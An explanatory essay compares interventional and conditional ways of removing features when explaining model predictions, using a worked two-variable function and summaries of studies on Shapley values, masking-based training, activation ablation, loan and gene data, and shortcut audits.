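When a researcher blacks out half of a photograph and a classifier answers "crossword puzzle", that answer is a fact about the classifier, even though the image is odd. Researchers disagree about whether it helps explain the prediction for the original photograph. On the interventional view, an experimenter should set inputs to chosen values and record what the model does. On the conditional view, the experimenter should replace missing content only with values that could plausibly occur alongside the rest of the image. Most of this debate concerns Shapley values for tables of data, with columns such as age or income as features, but the arguments also apply to image regions.

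### Four removals from one function

A function of two inputs shows how far the methods can differ:

`f(x1, x2) = x1 + 100*(x1 - x2)`

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, like the red and green values of a pixel in a greyscale photograph. The second term is then always zero, so the output is x1. At x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1.

| Removal | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
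| Set x2 to 0 | 101 | What would the model do with this altered input? |
| Average over the values x2 can have when x1 = 1 | 1 | What does the model do on real inputs with this x1? |
| Train a new model without x2 | 1 | What do the data allow a model to predict from x1 alone? |
| Replace the internal unit x1 − x2 with zero, its mean or a resampled value | 1 | What does this unit contribute on real inputs? |

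In the second row, x2 can only be 1, so averaging changes nothing. In the third, which is ROAR's approach, x1 contains everything the new model needs. In the fourth, the unit is 0 on every real input, so all three ablations insert the value already there.

The fourth result also depends on how the network computes the function. Suppose the unit holds x1 − x2 + 5 and the next layer subtracts the 5. The function is the same for every input, and mean and resample ablation still change nothing, but zero ablation now gives 1 − 500 = −499. The registers in DINO models showed a similar pattern, where zeroing them did a lot of damage and replacing them with realistic values did almost none.

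### The case for intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the features of an object in the world from the numbers that someone feeds into a program. In the world, features influence each other or share causes. In the program, the inputs alone cause the output, and an experimenter can set each one independently. Fixing some inputs has no effect on the others, so the inputs that the experimenter drops should keep their usual distribution:

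- Interventional: average `f(x1, X2)` over all values of X2 in the data.
- Conditional: average `f(x1, X2)` over only the values of X2 that occur with this x1.

Their main objection to the conditional average is that it can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Take the model `f = x1`, on data where x1 and x2 are both 0 or both 1, equally often. With neither value known, the average output is 0.5. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the conditional average to 1, because x1 must then be 1. So x2 adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25.

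The same calculation for three functions that agree on all the data gives these Shapley values at x1 = x2 = 1:

| Function | Interventional (x1, x2) | Conditional (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x1 + 100(x1 − x2) | 50.5, −50 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The interventional values distinguish the three functions, and the conditional values can't.

Janzing and colleagues also tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone motion data. They took the correct score for a feature to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the interventional values came closer to that score. This doesn't settle the dispute, because for a linear model that score is the interventional Shapley value, and anyone who takes the conditional view would reject it as the standard.

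### The case for realistic inputs

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) regard the identical conditional values in the table as an advantage. If a relation such as x1 − x2 = 0 always holds in the data, any multiple of x1 − x2 can be added to a model without changing its predictions on real data. This arbitrary addition changes an interventional explanation but not a conditional one.

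Someone could use this freedom to hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The fine-tuned network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. Its interventional Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

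An interventionist can reply that the new network may have stopped using the entry for sex and started using other columns that reveal it. The conditional value shows that information about sex is related to the predictions, but not which column the network uses. It would also be non-zero for a network that never received the entry. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that used four features to predict deaths. Body mass index was not one of them, but its conditional value was still non-zero because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

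Frye and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from artificial data with a known answer. Each example had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings came from the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, but the interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of them at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations had far fewer errors. The interventional method creates its own outliers because it mixes readings from different examples, which breaks the pattern the detector checks.

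In that test, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data and could sample from it. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so for images the conditional average has to be estimated. Covert and colleagues describe how common methods approximate it. A perfect inpainting model would draw samples from the right distribution. Filling a region with its mean value gives the right average only if the features are independent and the model is linear.

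Covert and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the conditional average. If a classifier's outputs are probabilities, its outputs for partial inputs should satisfy the laws of probability too. They prove that, for a given distribution of data, only the conditional average satisfies those laws. A fixed grey fill satisfies them only for an imaginary dataset in which the removed pixels are always grey, and blurring doesn't correspond to any dataset. But Covert and colleagues accept that the conditional average can make unused features look important, and that an interventional method may be better for studying how a model calculates its output.

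### Problems on both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures used to compute explanations, so the explanations made the models look fair.

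Conditional values have a different problem, because they depend on which features the researcher lists. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only if it has both the face and the body. Each gets half the credit. Suppose the face is then divided into two patches, either of which is enough to infer the other. When the features are added in random order, the body comes after at least one face patch two thirds of the time, so its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither the classifier nor the photograph has changed. Neighbouring patches often partly predict each other, so patch size could similarly affect a conditional attribution map.

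### The random seed and the untrained response

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject Hooker and colleagues' objection that accuracy could drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. They reply that when an experimenter replaces features in the input to one trained model and the prediction changes, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. A model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

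Their own objection is that such explanations are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect. People expect a feature's score to reflect what the model learned from data. But training data don't determine the response to an input unlike any of them, so that response depends heavily on the random starting weights and the engineer's design choices. Their example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. If the experimenter replaces a word with a special mask symbol, every explanation depends on the model's response to that symbol, which never appeared in the training data for this task.

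In the two-variable example, the result of setting x2 to zero depends on the starting weights. Suppose a linear model `w1*x1 + w2*x2` learns by gradient descent to output x1. Since x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, all models with w1 + w2 = 1 make the same correct predictions on it. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays fixed. If w1 starts 0.2 above w2, training ends with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and setting x2 to zero gives 0.6. If w1 starts 0.2 below w2, the same test gives 0.4. Training would produce the function f, which has weights of 101 and −100, if w1 started 201 above w2.

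This is a good reason not to treat the response as something the model learned. But the response is still a property of the trained model, and if the model ever receives an unequal pair, the starting weights will affect what it does.

Hase and colleagues propose making altered inputs familiar by training the model on them. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5 to 50 per cent of its words. On text classifiers, this reduced the damage from missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also nearly removed the differences between ways of masking a word.

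But explanation scores often got worse. In one case, removing the most important words reduced confidence by 24 points less than with ordinary training. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier scores were too good, because unfamiliar inputs can easily push a model to extreme confidence. The new models may also rely on different words. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on masked inputs, which is indirect evidence for their main claim. A direct test would check whether models trained from different seeds give more similar explanations.

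In the two-variable example, training on pairs with x2 set to zero would penalise the output of 101 and push it towards 1, which is the conditional average. The best possible model trained on masked inputs outputs this average. Training on masked inputs therefore makes the interventional and conditional answers agree by changing the model. This suits an engineer who is about to train a classifier and wants to explain it later, but not an auditor who has to examine one already in use.

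For vision transformers, Covert, Kim and Lee use a model trained with masking to define Shapley values for image patches. They then train a second transformer to estimate the values for all patches in a single run.

### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues tested when an explanation should be true to the model and when it should be true to the data. In their first case, a bank has refused a person's loan application. They trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave importance to features that the model didn't use.

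This test favours the interventional values because it changes one feature at a time and holds the rest fixed, which is the assumption behind those values. A real applicant may not be able to change one feature without affecting others. But the bank's decision depends on its own model, so a feature the model doesn't use can't help the applicant.

In the second case, the model is only a tool for learning about biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They first fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit across each group. Interventional values did about as well when they instead fitted a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. This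 second approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

The field has not settled on either approach. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the interventional version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called the conditional version standard. An audit with human analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), found that conditional explanations made the analysts more confident but no more accurate. That result is a reason to use these explanations cautiously, but it doesn't show which version describes a model better.

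### Units that only the experiment activates

The same dispute arises when researchers replace activations. The unit x1 − x2 is a hidden pathway like those described earlier, since it is 0 unless someone sets the inputs to different values.

Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which such a pathway produces the expected answer. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second unit, but never the third. The experimenter takes an activation from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, a common test of whether that difference represents the class. In one of the two cases, the score becomes positive only because the third unit switches on. The experiment appears to confirm how the network recognises class A, but it used a pathway that no natural example uses.

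Liu and Chen propose testing this by repeating the intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. In the two-variable example, the unit x1 − x2 is always 0 on such inputs. Holding it at 0 after setting x2 to 0 brings the output back from 101 to 1, so the hidden pathway accounted for the whole change.

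In language models with planted pathways, the test was scored on how well it separated right answers that depended on the pathway from other right answers, with 0.5 being chance. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their natural ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Variants that also compare combinations of units did better in most of these cases, but none was reliable in all of them.

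### Matching the removal to its purpose

An audit for a shortcut needs an intervention because it has to separate features that usually occur together. Suppose x1 stands for a husky, x2 stands for snow, and the training photographs always show both. The models `f = x1` and `f = x2` then make the same predictions on every training photograph, so conditional averaging can't distinguish a classifier that recognises the dog from one that recognises the snow. Retraining without one of the features can't either, because the new classifier learns from whatever remains. Setting x2 to zero does distinguish them, because it changes only the output of `f = x2`.

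The altered image should be one the classifier could be given in use, such as a husky on grass, rather than one with a black rectangle over the snow. In the greyscale example, the output of 101 matters little in practice unless someone might give the model a colour photograph. Conditional values are more useful when an auditor suspects that other features reveal a sensitive one, as in the census data, though finding out how they do so takes further experiments.

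An engineer who wants to predict failures under occlusion, such as mud on a camera lens, needs the model's response to the covered image. Missingness bias is then part of the result and shouldn't be corrected. Conditional averaging and retraining would both give 1 in the example and miss the failure. The test should closely imitate the real obstruction, because the size of the error depends on the fill. Setting x2 to 0 gives 101, but setting it to 0.9 gives 11.

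Grant and colleagues argue that, when describing a mechanism, whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a component contributes on real images, the replacement should be a value the component could have there, and its effect on later layers should stay within their normal behaviour. By that standard, the unit x1 − x2 contributes nothing, and "the output is x1" fully describes the function on real inputs. The description fails when x1 and x2 differ. With x2 at zero, for example, ablating the unit changes the output from 101 to 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states, and repeat the intervention in different contexts.
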